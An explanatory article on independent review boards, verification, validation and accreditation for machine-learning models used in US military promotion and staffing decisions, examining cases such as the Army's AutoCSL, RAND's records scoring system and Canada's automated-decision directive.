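# Review boards for algorithms used in promotion and staffing: who sits on them, conflicts of interest and independence

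## What is a review board for personnel models?

A personnel model is a statistical or machine-learning model whose output informs decisions about hiring, promotion, assignment, retention, dismissal or staffing levels. A review board is a group of people who examine such a model and how an organisation uses it, then advise on or decide whether and how the organisation may keep using it.

Most of these models learn from data on past employees whose outcomes are known, such as who was promoted and who quit. The algorithm finds patterns in the data that it can apply to people whose outcomes are not yet known. If the old decisions were unfair, the patterns will reproduce that unfairness. *Legal, Moral, and Ethical Implications of Machine Learning for Personnel Management* (Gelder, Lockwood and colleagues, 2023) contains the fullest direct proposal for boards to catch such problems. The paper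 was published by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which runs federally funded research centres for the US government.

### Four kinds of personnel model

A screening model removes people from a competition before anyone reads their files closely. In autumn 2025, the US Army's Human Resources Command announced one for the boards that promote noncommissioned officers (sergeants and their equivalents). Col. Tom Malejko, the command's chief talent analytics officer, said the system would remove candidates who are not really competitive so that board members could spend their time on those who are, according to MeriTalk, a government-technology news outlet. Task & Purpose reports that these boards are a pilot and that the Army plans to apply the lessons to officer boards. Malejko wants computers to apply the clear-cut criteria and people to make the judgments that only people can make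 well.

Scoring models give each person a number or a rank. Automatically scored job interviews are a common civilian example. *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* (2024), a systematic review of work on algorithmic bias, names them alongside résumé screeners and notes the widespread worry that such assessments perpetuate inequality. A ranking becomes a screen when someone sets a cutoff. When the Army selects battalion commanders, an algorithm generates the invitations to a long and expensive assessment event. According to DefenseScoop's *How the Army built an algorithm to generate invitations for battalion commander* (2023), the Army starts with every eligible officer in the eligible branches and narrows the list to those with the strongest files, so the rest never reach the human assessors.

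Matching models pair people with jobs. The Navy's Project Compass compares what the service knows about each sailor with the posts it most needs to fill, then emails sailors suggestions before they enter the internal job market. According to Military Times' *AI-powered tool helps Navy talk thousands of sailors out of leaving* (2026), sailors who receive the emails submit an average of three applications, compared with two for other sailors. The Navy hopes that more applications will lead to better pairings, but the number of applications alone doesn't measure the quality of the pairings.

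Forecasting models estimate how many people an organisation will have or need. In a fictional case from Gelder and colleagues, the Air Force Reserve and Guard predict how many people will leave each specialty each quarter, so that planners can budget for training places a year or more ahead. The model uses individual records, but its dashboard shows planners only totals by specialty, region and similar categories.

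That kind of forecast differs from a prediction about a named person. The Navy's Full Power Navy programme also concerns departures, but it identifies individual sailors whose data suggest they are close to leaving, and prompts their commanders to talk to them and perhaps offer a different posting. An error in the retention model therefore changes what the Navy offers a particular sailor, whereas an error in the training forecast leaves some classrooms too full or too empty. Gelder and colleagues also think group-level predictions are likely to be sounder than individual ones, so they ask for more care where a model informs decisions about individuals.

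### The two boards, and the people around the model

A promotion board is the panel that decides or recommends who rises in rank, such as whether a given captain should become a major. A review board evaluates the model that the promotion board may be using. Its members ask whether the score in that captain's file is accurately labeled, whether the law allows it there, and whether the promotion board knows how to read it. The two names are easy to confuse, and Gelder and colleagues sometimes write "promotion review board" when they mean the panel that judges officers.

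The promotion board is poorly placed to answer those questions. Its members have many files to review before a deadline, they see the score but not the code that produced it, and they are among the parties with something to gain.

Four parties have an interest in any personnel model. The first is the sponsor, the office that commissions the model and pays for it. Its officials want a faster or better personnel system and results they can cite. Navy leaders, for instance, credit Full Power Navy with persuading 3,300 sailors who had begun to leave to stay. In *Modernizing Department of Defense Civilian Human Resources*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Crosby, Thompson and colleagues found that officials also seemed to judge an AI tool's helpfulness largely by the hours it would save. That finding is suggestive at most, because it rests on interviews with six people, some of whom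 the researchers reached through other interviewees.

The developer is the team or vendor that builds the model. Developers want the model to be accurate and to be adopted. A vendor's next contract or an in-house team's reputation may depend on its adoption.

The user is the office or panel that relies on the output. Promotion board members want less to read and a common standard for comparing very different careers. Their wish for help is reasonable, because people on boards overlook things and get tired.

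The people a model scores want a correct record, a fair chance on their own merits and, often, to know what the model has predicted about them. Crosby and colleagues cite several studies that found job applicants sceptical of AI-driven hiring. The interests of the people scored can conflict directly with the sponsor's. For example, some existing military performance metrics are largely hidden from the service members they describe, and Gelder and colleagues give arguments for and against this secrecy. Below-average but still useful officers might quit if they learned their ranking, which is a reason for secrecy if the aim is to keep them in the service. But officers who never learn how the service rates them have little idea what to improve.

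All four parties therefore have a vested interest, meaning that they could gain or lose money, career prospects, time or reputation depending on whether the organisation uses the model or what scores it produces.

### Forms of review

A review board is one of several ways to check a model, and most organisations that build models already use at least one of the others.

In peer review, qualified experts who did not build the model examine it. They usually give comments and leave the decision to someone else.

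Defence analysts shorten verification, validation and accreditation to VV&A. Verification is a technical check that the developers built the model as specified, and validation is a check that it represents reality well enough for its purpose. Accreditation is the official approval of the model for that purpose.

In an outside audit, a firm or public body separate from the organisation tests the model, or the results of using it, against stated criteria and reports its findings.

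A research ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, examines research on human subjects before it starts to protect the participants. Its remit overlaps only slightly with personnel models. Gelder and colleagues point out that an IRB may have jurisdiction if an organisation introduces a model as a formal study meant to add to general knowledge, and could then provide some of the ethical oversight. An employer that is only assessing its own processes would not normally involve an IRB.

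A review board examines the model and the personnel decision together, so its members need to understand both. An ad hoc board meets for one model or question and then dissolves, while a standing board is permanent and oversees many models.

### The IDA proposal

The Pentagon's personnel office, formally the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Personnel and Readiness, sponsored the IDA paper. The research ran from March 2020 to May 2022, and IDA published the paper in April 2023. Most of its roughly 100 pages cover ethics, discrimination law and statistical measures of fairness. The recommendation on review bodies takes up about one page near the end.

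Gelder and colleagues write that it "may be appropriate" to set up ad hoc or standing bodies to oversee how the services use machine-learning models in personnel management, but they do not choose between the two. They think the case is strongest when a model is used in a process that people already watch closely, such as promotion boards. For models that affect individual careers less, such as budget projections or aggregate staffing forecasts, they think robust peer review or some form of VV&A may be enough. They regard machine learning as a tool that is only as sensitive as the issue it is applied to, so many models would need no legal and ethical review. If reviewers are short of time or money, they should start with the riskiest applications.

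Gelder and colleagues ask for board members with expertise in machine learning, law, and the personnel process that the model will feed. People with a "significant vested interest" in the use of the model should stay off the board or have only limited membership. The board also needs to be independent enough to carry out what they call a genuine review. They do not specify how much independence that is, when an interest becomes significant, or who appoints the members.

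Gelder and colleagues are more definite about access. The board should have the code, the data and a working environment in which to run the model, so that it can do its own tests instead of relying on the developer's. They would also prefer the developer to release the model to an open-source community, to help peer reviewers and anyone else who wants to examine it further. This looks optimistic for a model trained on military personnel records, since they stress elsewhere in the paper how sensitive such data are. Finally, the board should give feedback quickly enough to suit agile development, in which programmers release and revise software in short cycles. A slow board could delay both the launch of a good model and the correction of a bad one. They also warn that a badly designed review can put accountability in the wrong place.

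Gelder and colleagues base this recommendation on ethical theory, law and four invented scenarios, and they report no trial in which a board reviewed a real personnel model. The proposal does not seem to have been central to IDA's own account of the work. The Institute for Defense Analyses' short summary of the paper, *Legal, Ethical and Moral Implications of Machine Learning* (2024), reproduces the checklist of questions for planning, data selection, design and implementation but leaves out the review bodies.

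### The promotion vignette

The scenario that best shows what a review board would have to do involves a panel of senior officers choosing which O-3s (captains, or lieutenants in the Navy) to promote to O-4 (major, or lieutenant commander). Each member has sworn to act without prejudice or partiality. To keep out outside influence, only the civilian secretary of the service may address them in person, except on administrative matters, and any other information must reach them in writing and go into the record. They have too many files to read properly. They miss things, and their standards change as the days go on.

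In the story, each member also receives a few automated metrics, some of which come from machine learning. Separate metrics estimate how likely the officer is to complete the key assignments of the next rank, to qualify for a command years later, and to stay for at least five more years. The members also see whether the officer has skills that the service expects to lack within three years.

When Gelder and colleagues wrote, no US service used machine-learning metrics of this kind in promotions. The services have since moved closer, with the Army's screening pilot and the Air Force's experiments in automating parts of its officer boards. The Air Force's senior enlisted leader, quoted in Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026), insisted that AI would not pick the officers.

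The example that Gelder and colleagues give has no review board, but their questions about the example show why they want three kinds of expert on such a board. Since 2013, Pentagon policy has let promotion boards consider automated computer summaries of an officer's official record. A lawyer would first have to decide whether a "summary" can include a comparison with the other candidates or a forecast based on the later careers of earlier cohorts. Gelder and colleagues concede that they interpret the policy in their example far more broadly than anyone does in practice.

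The machine-learning specialist would want to know whether the scores stay accurate across different groups and over time. Women could not serve in some combat posts until fairly recently, so the records contain few women with long careers in them, and a model may wrongly predict that those now serving will soon leave. The paper describes a test for this kind of problem, in which the reviewer trains the same model on data ending five years ago, two years ago and today, then gives each version the same officers' current records and checks whether the predictions differ. A reviewer who had only the developer's documentation could not run this test, which is a practical reason for the demand for code, data and somewhere to run them.

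Someone who knows promotion boards would ask how members will use the numbers. Air Force boards already rely heavily on a senior rater's "Definitely Promote" mark, and a probability printed at the top of a file could influence them as much. Gelder and colleagues suggest withholding the metrics until members have read the rest of the file, or providing them only for borderline candidates. A harder question is how far an officer's prospects should depend on how other people with similar records fared. Giving too much weight to projected performance could shut out a talented officer with an unusual background before they have had a chance to prove themselves.

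Some faults would appear only once a model was in use. Gelder and colleagues imagine a promotion board using a metric built from the early careers of successful senior officers. The metric leads the board to favour certain kinds of combat experience much more than before, and the service ends up with the wrong mix of specialties. Reviewers would need the promotion results as well as the code to notice this.

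## What review do the US military's promotion and staffing models get?

The armed services mostly rely on the offices that build or use personnel models to check them. A search of public accounts found no independent review board for any of the systems below. One may still exist, because the services publish little about how they test their models, and most of what is public comes from the officials in charge of the models.

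### AutoCSL and the officers it missed

AutoCSL, the algorithm behind the Army's invitations to battalion command assessment, has the longest public record. Boards of senior officers used to travel to Fort Knox, Kentucky, to read files and choose whom to invite to the Command Assessment Program. The assessment then included a second board. DefenseScoop reports that Al Eggerton, a senior official in the Army's personnel directorate, asked whether automation could replace one of the boards. The Innovation Cell of Army Human Resources Command, under Col. Kristin Saling, took on the job. Tom Malejko, then a major and the command's chief data scientist, led the work.

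McClure (2023) gives the command's own account in *Army Human Resources Command uses machine learning algorithm to generate invitations*. She writes that the algorithm replaced eight selection boards and completed a process in under 18 hours that normally takes six to eight weeks.

Malejko's team trained the model on about 300,000 past evaluations. It uses the senior rater's short narrative and the boxes that the rater and senior rater each ticked. Raters can't put everyone in the top box, and senior raters can put at most 49% of the officers they rate there. The model is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees into one score. The team found it about as accurate as more complex models and easier to explain. Staff could look up why an evaluation had received its score, and Malejko thinks this helped win over senior leaders.

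The model scored 96.4% of individual evaluations within half a point of a human score. This figure measures agreement with past readers, and an officer they would have scored highly may still be a poor commander. Neither DefenseScoop nor McClure gives the length of the scale, and half a point is a much larger error on a six-point scale than on a 100-point one.

The figure also applies to single evaluations, while the Army invites people based on their whole files. If each file held ten evaluations and errors fell at random, about 31% of files would contain at least one score that is off by more than half a point. In most of those files, the error would probably make little difference to the total.

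But some of the errors were systematic. In one year the algorithm left out more than 30 officers whom the Army then had to invite by hand. Maj. Gen. Hope Rampy, who commands Army Human Resources Command, blamed how certain branches word their evaluations, which had led the algorithm to exclude people in military intelligence, according to Task & Purpose. She did not say which year this was, but it was probably not 2023, when Army leaders made just over a dozen substitutions to the list.

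Malejko's team had kept branch, race and gender out of the training inputs, but this does not prevent the kind of error Rampy described. If raters in one branch praise their best officers in unusual words, a model trained mostly on other branches' praise can score those officers too low, even without a field that identifies their branch. A reviewer who asked only whether the model used branch as an input would have missed the problem. Comparing the model's errors across branches would have had a good chance of finding it.

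### Who checked AutoCSL?

In 2023, Saling's team ran the algorithm on a Thursday night and sent the ranked list to the branches, whose staff manage officers' careers. The team and branch staff spent Friday morning reviewing the list, and the commanding general had an approved list by about 2 p.m. Branch staff could nominate promising officers they thought the algorithm had overlooked.

This check had power, since it put people back on the list, but it depended on a career manager already knowing the officer and thinking highly of them. An overlooked officer without an advocate in the branch would not have received an invitation. Malejko describes only additions, so it is unclear whether anyone looked for officers the model had wrongly invited.

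For the same reason, the number of corrections doesn't reliably show how many errors the algorithm makes. MeriTalk reports that it now misses fewer than five officers a year, and Rampy attributes the improvement to retraining. She may well be right, since the team planned from the start to retrain the model each year on new evaluations. But the count would also fall if branch staff grew to trust the list and checked it less closely. To distinguish between these explanations, the Army could give a panel a random sample of rejected files, without the model's scores, and count how many of those officers the panel would have invited.

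An earlier plan was closer to such a test. Before the first live run, Saling told Federal News Network that the Army would use the model alongside its traditional boards for a year and compare the results. By then the team had trained the model on about 140,000 evaluations and planned to rank about 1,800 records. Generals would spend about three days on quality control instead of three weeks reading files. Accounts of the 2023 run describe a morning with career managers but don't mention the three days with generals. A search found no published results from the side-by-side comparison.

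The team studied cases in which the model and the human readers disagreed sharply. Saling says the model's score sometimes reflected something a reader had missed, and on several occasions was fairer than a harsh reader's. This is plausible, given how tired board members get. But colleagues of the man who had built the model decided which score was fairer.

They had also kept data on race, gender and branch to check for bias afterwards. Saling told DefenseScoop that the files of women and minority officers do not score as strongly as those of white men. Branch may explain some of the gap, since infantry and armour carry more prestige and have more white men, but she did not yet know how much. The model learned from human scores, so the gap may predate it. Saling described the question as one for a future study, "well beyond what we're doing with the boards", but the Army had already sent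 out invitations based on the model. A review board with control over the launch date could have asked for the study first.

The general who approved the list commanded the organisation that had built the model. The assessment programme belongs to the Army's Chief of Staff, according to its director in the U.S. Army's *Army Command Assessment Program ‘turning heads’ in fourth year of leadership selections*. The Chief of Staff's office therefore used the model and had enough rank to demand changes, but none of these accounts describes it testing the model.

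### The pilot for sergeants' boards

The Army's October 2025 pilot applies the same approach to enlisted promotions, and Malejko is again one of its public advocates. Existing rules require boards to give every soldier under consideration an order-of-merit score, including those with no realistic chance of promotion.

Officials describe two tasks for the software, which need different kinds of review. The first is checking prerequisites, such as schooling and previous jobs. Anyone with access to a soldier's record can check the results. The second is scoring evaluation reports, which AutoCSL got wrong for military intelligence. A reviewer would need to test the scoring statistically, across thousands of soldiers.

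The Army says it has built in safeguards. The software ignores names, so that it can't infer a soldier's likely ethnicity from them, and it ignores branch and rank. These controls are sensible, but they have the same weakness as AutoCSL's, because the words of an evaluation can still reveal the same information.

Malejko says people can also override the computer at every step. But an override is only useful if someone opens the file, and the pilot is meant to reduce the number of files board members open.

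Rampy adds that a team reviews each step of the AI's recommendation for bias and fairness. MeriTalk does not report who is on this team, whether its members answer to the developers, or whether they could stop the pilot, so it is unclear whether the team resembles a review board.

*Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks* (Terrill, 2026) reports Salesforce's announcement that Army Human Resources Command and the Defense Department had also approved its autonomous agents for work with sensitive information. The platform received Impact Level 5 authorisation, a security rating for sensitive but unclassified work. Because the rating covers data protection, a model could receive it and still rank soldiers badly.

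### The Air Force, the Navy and the Marine Corps

The Air Force has a permanent "AI Action Team" whose duties include the ethics of AI. Chief Master Sgt. David Wolfe, the service's senior enlisted leader, began assembling it in December 2025. It grew from about 30 people to about 100 by May 2026, Military Times reports. The team helps leaders think through ethical problems, but it also trains airmen to use AI and looks for new applications. These jobs conflict, since someone who has proposed an application has a reason to want it to pass the ethical review.

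Wolfe gave priority to candidates who knew about current AI developments. The IDA proposal calls for lawyers and promotion specialists on a review board, but Military Times does not mention either group or any power to reject a model.

Wolfe listed screening and ranking for promotion boards among the new uses, but he described the current experiments only as background automation that makes a file easier for a human to read. The two uses would need quite different reviews, because a tool that tidies a file can mislead by leaving something out, while a ranking gives board members a judgment of an officer before they begin. The report does not identify who built the experimental tools or who is testing them.

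The Air Force Manpower Analysis Agency develops and tests CASTLE, a set of applications that forecast the size and make-up of the force. According to *AFMAA uses AI to predict Air Force’s future*, an article from the military's media service, DVIDS, the agency trained the model on decades of promotion, retention and recruitment data. Leaders can change a plan and see the projected effect. The forecasts inform decisions on recruiting, incentives and promotion rates, so they can affect an individual's chances of promotion even when they don't identify anyone.

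One of the agency's analysts says that a staffing decision takes 30 years to have its full effect and that predictions become less certain further into the future. An outside analyst could test a model without waiting that long by training it on records up to 2006 and comparing its forecasts with the Air Force's actual personnel in later years. The article mentions no test by anyone outside the agency.

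Navy officials said in late April 2026 that they were expanding a pilot that recommends next jobs to sailors based on their skills and experience. Sailors can ignore a bad suggestion with little harm, but they will find it harder to notice a suitable job that the model never suggests. To detect such omissions, a reviewer would have to compare the suggestions that similar sailors receive. The Military Times report on the expansion describes no such check.

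Job matching carries higher stakes in the Army's civilian workforce. USBE and Information Technology's *An AI-Powered Job Matching Tool and Workforce Restructuring*, which summarises a DefenseScoop report, says an AI tool has helped match at least 6,000 people. Army commands were declaring thousands of posts excess at the same time, so some employees may have needed a match to stay employed. The summary doesn't name a reviewer for the tool either.

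The Marine Corps will use an AI-enabled platform to assess colonels who hope to become generals. The platform is one of six versions of the Joint Warfighter Evaluation, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in September 2026 for officers competing for their first star. Military Times, relying on internal documents that Fox News obtained, reports that up to 175 Marine colonels will take an eight-hour remote assessment with written work and situational-judgment tests. The Pentagon had not confirmed these details at the time of the article. It is also unclear whether the AI will score the colonels' answers or only present the problems, which a reviewer would need to know first.

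The first assessments will run from February to June 2027, and the promotion boards will meet from July to September. Stuart Scheller, the Pentagon adviser who leads the effort, says officials haven't decided how much weight the boards should give the results. The Pentagon plans to study the first cycle before deciding how much the evaluation should influence later boards, and the office planning that study is also promoting the evaluation. Boards may therefore see the first colonels' results before anyone knows whether high scorers make better generals. With at most 175 Marines a year, only some of whom will be promoted, it could take many years to find out.

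### RAND's scoring system and its safety tests

RAND has published much more than the services have on building and testing promotion models. In *The Personnel Records Scoring System*, Schulker, Williams and colleagues (2024) used the text of Air Force officers' performance reports to predict who would be selected for lieutenant colonel and colonel, and how education boards would score officers. They split the text into individual terms, noted which terms each record contained, and fitted a model linking the terms to past decisions.

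Simple linear models predicted the results about as well as deep learning did. They are also easier to inspect, because a reviewer can see the weight of each term. The most influential terms matched statements that expert raters would recognise as important. This is some evidence that the model does not rely on meaningless patterns, but it does not show that the experts' own habits were fair, since a model that copied unfair habits would pass the same test.

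The researchers also propose reports that pick out the most significant statements in an officer's record, favourable and unfavourable. People would still make the decision, but the choice of statements would influence it. The reports would tend to omit a statement that past boards ignored, even if it described the kind of officer the Air Force now needs.

A companion volume, RAND's *Safe Use of Machine Learning for Air Force Human Resource Management*, offers a framework for measuring and improving the safety of such systems. The same authors built both the framework and the models they tried it on, using promotion and education boards as examples. This is a reasonable way to develop a method and shows that it is workable. However, it is weak evidence that the framework would catch a mistake the developers had not thought of, because they would probably overlook the same mistake when writing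 the tests. A more informative test would be for a separate team to apply the framework to a model with a known fault, such as AutoCSL's trouble with the wording of military intelligence evaluations.

*Leveraging Machine Learning to Improve Human Resource Management* (Schulker, Walsh and colleagues, 2024), the overview of the project, defines a safe system as accurate, fair and explainable. It recommends that the Department of the Air Force publish acceptable limits for these qualities in different classes of use. It also advises the department to begin with less important decisions, or to give a model little influence, and then gradually increase the importance of the decisions or the model's influence. Published limits would let a review board hold a developer to a standard that neither had devised for that review. However, the overview makes the department responsible for testing systems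 that the department itself would use.

*Improving the Personnel Records Scoring System* (Hyde, Lim and colleagues, 2025) extends RAND's prototype to enlisted personnel and reports higher accuracy on stricter measures. The best models combine performance reports with administrative data. The report recommends that the Air Force start using the system for field grade officers (majors to colonels) and senior enlisted personnel, and explore automated feedback to the people it scores. None of its main recommendations calls for an outside review before the system is used.

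Hyde and colleagues also describe the tool as an objective benchmark for comparing the decisions of raters and development teams. The tool is consistent, but its measure of a successful career is based on earlier promotions, so it can show where a rater departs from past practice but not whether the rater or past practice is right. RAND's research reports go through peer review, which checks the methods but gives the reviewers no say in whether the Air Force uses the model.

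### What may officer promotion boards use?

Any model for officer promotions must comply with the Department of Defense's *DoD Commissioned Officer Promotion Program Procedures* (Instruction 1320.14, 2020). A search found no later change to the relevant passages. The instruction still allows the automated computer summaries that Gelder and colleagues discuss, and leaves each service to define them in its own regulations. The service secretary designates in writing who may prepare factual summaries. The rules on summaries do not require anyone to test the software.

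If a forecast about an officer counts as outside information and not as a summary, the instruction is much stricter. The service secretary, or a designated Senate-confirmed civilian official, must find that the forecast is substantiated, relevant and likely to matter to the board. The officer must receive notice, a copy of the forecast and a reasonable chance to send the board written comments.

RAND's proposed highlights fall between the two. Every statement would come from the record, but a model of past decisions would choose which ones to show. A service could call this a factual summary and avoid the duty to notify anyone. Whoever reviews the model would need to decide whether the highlights count as a factual summary before a board saw them.

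A service may stop a promotion board from considering an officer only if a separate screening board recommends it. The officer must first receive notice of the screening board and the records it will use, and have a chance to comment. An algorithm that removed officers by itself, as the sergeants' pilot may do with uncompetitive soldiers, would not meet these conditions. AutoCSL could presumably go ahead because an invitation to command assessment is not a promotion.

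The instruction also bars anyone whose main job is to manage the careers of the officers under consideration from serving as a recorder. Recorders support the board and must be present when it deliberates. For AutoCSL, career managers were the main check on the list. They were useful because they knew the officers, but under the promotion rules, that familiarity is a reason to exclude them.

Malejko said in October 2025 that the Army needed further authority from Congress before it could extend its approach for sergeants to officers. A search found no law granting that authority. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets military policy, contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, by the Institute for Law & AI's count. One requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. The framework could eventually give promotion models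 a common test, but it would not change who may screen officers.

The bills for fiscal 2027 don't appear to fill the gap. The main proposals on officer promotions and dismissals listed in the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) concern delays, withheld nominations and the early removal of generals. Legislators are worried about political interference by senior officials, and none of the listed proposals mentions algorithms. The House passed its bill in July 2026, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

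The personnel section of the House Armed Services Committee's proposed *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, as it stood in May 2026, would have the Army run a three-year pilot that includes analytics to inform decisions about readiness and retention. The Army would have to report to Congress on its plan, milestones, costs, performance measures and any further authority it needs, but the proposal does not require an independent check of the analytics.

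## When is peer review or verification, validation and accreditation enough?

Gelder and colleagues think peer review or verification, validation and accreditation may be enough for models with little effect on individual careers. Whether that is a safe threshold depends on what these lighter procedures check and who can reject a model at the end.

### VV&A for a promotion score

The Department of Defense sets its rules for VV&A in Instruction 5000.61, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024). The rules apply to any model that supports the department's processes, products or procedures, and a model can be any mathematical or logical representation of a process. Software that scores officers' files seems to fit that wording.

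It is less clear that personnel offices read it that way. The Department of the Army's *Management of Army Modeling and Simulation* (2025), which implements the instruction for the Army, lists six communities of model users: acquisition, analysis, experimentation, intelligence, testing and training. Personnel is not among them. The regulation also sets out duties for the deputy chiefs of staff for intelligence, operations, logistics and several other fields, but has no separate entry for the deputy chief of staff for personnel.

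The Army regulation describes the steps in more detail than the Pentagon's instruction does. For a model that ranks captains' files for a promotion board, they would look roughly like this:

| Stage | What someone checks | Who does it | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | Which question the score answers, which decisions will rest on it, and what happens if it is wrong | Application sponsor | Problem statement |
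| Planning | Which tests to run and what result is good enough, such as the highest tolerable error rate in any branch | Verification and validation agent; accreditation agent, working with the developer and the sponsor | Verification and validation plan; accreditation plan |
| Verification | Whether the code follows its specification, for example by counting each evaluation once | Verification and validation agent | Verification and validation report |
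| Validation | Whether the scores match reality well enough for this use | Verification and validation agent | Verification and validation report |
| Accreditation | Whether the evidence meets the criteria in the plan | Accreditation agent assesses; application sponsor decides | Accreditation report |

The application sponsor is the office that wants the model's results for a particular purpose. For a promotion score, that would presumably be the command that runs the boards. The sponsor authorises the agents who do the testing and the assessment.

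For a personnel model, the problem statement may be the most useful of these documents. In it, the sponsor has to state who would be harmed by a wrong score. The sponsor does this before anyone has seen a result, when there is less temptation to play the harm down.

The Pentagon's instruction also requires the records to identify, at a minimum, the version of the model, its intended use, the sources and dates of its data, its known limitations and the person or organisation that checked it. The instruction describes uncertainty quantification, which estimates how far an output might be off, but does not require it. A promotion board would benefit from these estimates. If each score could be wrong by half a point, an officer with 7.4 is not clearly ahead of one with 7.2, but a ranked list still puts the first above the second.

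Under the Army regulation, a model needs new accreditation if the sponsor puts it to a different use, if a new reference version comes out, or if the last accreditation is more than three years old. A promotion-scoring model retrained on each year's evaluations could therefore need accreditation every year, if each retrained model counts as a new version. Some of that work could be automated. Gelder and colleagues suggest "ethical unit tests", a fixed set of checks that developers run on every version before release. One such test might flag any large gap between two groups' scores so that a person looks into the cause.

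### The error in Washington's teacher ratings

In December 2013, The Washington Post reported that Washington DC's public schools had given 44 teachers the wrong performance rating because of a mistake in calculating their scores. The schools had dismissed one of the 44 for a low rating.

A contractor, Mathematica Policy Research, calculated the teachers' "value-added" scores. For these scores, a statistician uses pupils' earlier results and other information about them to predict how well they should do on a test, then credits or blames the teacher for the difference. About 470 teachers had such scores, so the mistake affected more than 9% of them. Half of the wrong ratings were too high and half were too low.

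Verification is meant to catch faults like this. A second programmer could have written new code from the formula, run it on the same pupils' data and compared the two sets of scores. The programmer would have had to compare them teacher by teacher, because errors in both directions can leave the average almost unchanged.

Verification could not have settled the larger argument about these ratings, which was whether anyone can separate a teacher's effect on test results from everything else in a pupil's life. If the formula was unfair, code that implemented it correctly would still have produced unfair ratings for all 470 teachers.

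### What should a promotion score match?

Validators need a referent, the term in the Pentagon's instruction for an established body of knowledge about the thing a model represents. Engineers validating a simulation of a tank's gun can fire the gun and compare the results, but nobody has an equivalent record of which captains should have been promoted to major.

A validator could compare a model's scores with past boards' choices, with later performance ratings or with how long officers stayed in the service. The same model may do well on one comparison and badly on another. Choosing among them is mostly a decision about what the Army wants from its majors, and a statistician has no special authority to make it.

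Civilian employers have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025) evaluates recent research against the two main American standards for selection tests, the federal Uniform Guidelines of 1978 and the principles of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. Both cover whether a test relates to the job and whether it scores people reliably. An employer can show that a test relates to the job by correlating scores with later performance or by showing that the test covers knowledge and skills the job requires.

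Campion concludes that machine-learning tools can meet these standards. In the studies he reviews, their scores predict job performance about as well as mental ability tests do. The correlation is about 0.20, or about 0.40 after the usual statistical corrections. Squaring those figures shows that the scores account for about 4% or 16% of the variation in performance between employees, which leaves most of it unexplained. Campion may still be right that the tools are worth using, since the older methods are no better. But a validator can only report the correlation, and someone else has to decide whether it is high enough to justify leaving a captain's file unread.

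He also reports that the models' scores match human raters' scores about as closely as the raters' scores match each other, and that the models did not widen the gaps between racial and gender groups. These results are encouraging, but he goes too far in writing that machine learning is incapable of subjectivity and bias, since a model trained on raters' scores can reproduce the raters' biases.

### How an average can hide a fault

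Suppose a promotion model screens 2,000 files and wrongly excludes 30 officers. The error rate is 1.5%, and many validators would pass the model. Now suppose all 30 belong to one branch with 120 officers. The error rate is 25% in that branch and zero everywhere else. If the errors had fallen at random, the branch would have had about two.

Even 25% may understate the damage, because most officers in any branch would have missed selection anyway. If only 40 of the 120 deserved a place, the model has excluded three-quarters of those 40. AutoCSL seems to have had this kind of problem with the military intelligence branch.

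A validator will find it only by calculating error rates for each branch. Demanding a low rate in every conceivable group would be impractical, since one mistake in a specialty of ten officers is a 10% error rate. Someone therefore has to choose which groups to test and how large a gap to tolerate, preferably before the results come in. Under the Army regulation, the accreditation agent makes these choices with the developer, the testers and the sponsor, but not with the officers in the small branch.

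### Who accredits the model?

Under the Army regulation, the application sponsor is "the ultimate accreditation authority" and makes the final decision. The accreditation agent's findings only inform that decision.

The Pentagon's instruction defines the accreditation authority as the organisation or individual responsible for approving the model's use, and does not require it to be separate from the user. The Coast Guard's *COMDTINST 5200.40*, an older instruction, treats the user and the accreditation authority as one role, held by the senior manager or commander who approves the model for a particular purpose or answers for the decisions it supports.

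This makes sense for many military simulations. A commander who plans an operation with a bad simulation will suffer for it, and so has a strong reason to want an honest assessment. The incentives are much weaker for a promotion score. The personnel office saves weeks of reading whether the scores are right or wrong, and an officer harmed by a wrong score may never learn of it. The Army also ends up with a worse major, but the effect appears only years later and is hard to trace to the model.

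An outsider therefore learns from a promotion score's accreditation that the office that wanted the score is satisfied with it. This still has some value, because the agents may be frank and must leave a written record that others can examine. The Coast Guard instruction also describes independent verification and validation, in which people who did not develop the model test it. It calls for "a reasonable degree of organizational separation" between the testers and the developers, but not complete independence. The testers still report to a sponsor who wants the model, and nobody in the process can overrule that sponsor.

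The Pentagon does bring in an outsider when it tests weapons. Guidance for those tests from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) requires the agency running a test to make its own assessment of any model it relies on. DOT&E must also review and agree to the agency's accreditation plan before the agency carries it out. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) has since replaced several older memorandums on the subject.

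The services could adopt this step for promotion scores. An office outside the personnel command would approve the tests and the pass marks before anyone saw the results. It could require error rates by branch, for example. This would take much less time than a full board review, although the sponsor would still decide whether to use the model.

### Canada's published peer reviews

Canada's federal government relies on peer review and makes the findings public, under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, which the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines as decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It would therefore cover a system that produces a score for a human board to consult,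 even if the board makes the decision.

The directive also covers decisions about the government's own staff. According to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a 2023 revision extended it to internal services, including hiring, performance management and the security screening of employees.

A department begins with an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score puts the project at one of four levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* distinguishes the levels by the effects of the decisions, which range from reversible and brief at the lowest level to irreversible and perpetual at the highest. Each level has its own required safeguards. According to a newer version of the guidance, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, putting those safeguards in place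 does not lower the level, and only a new assessment with updated information can change it.

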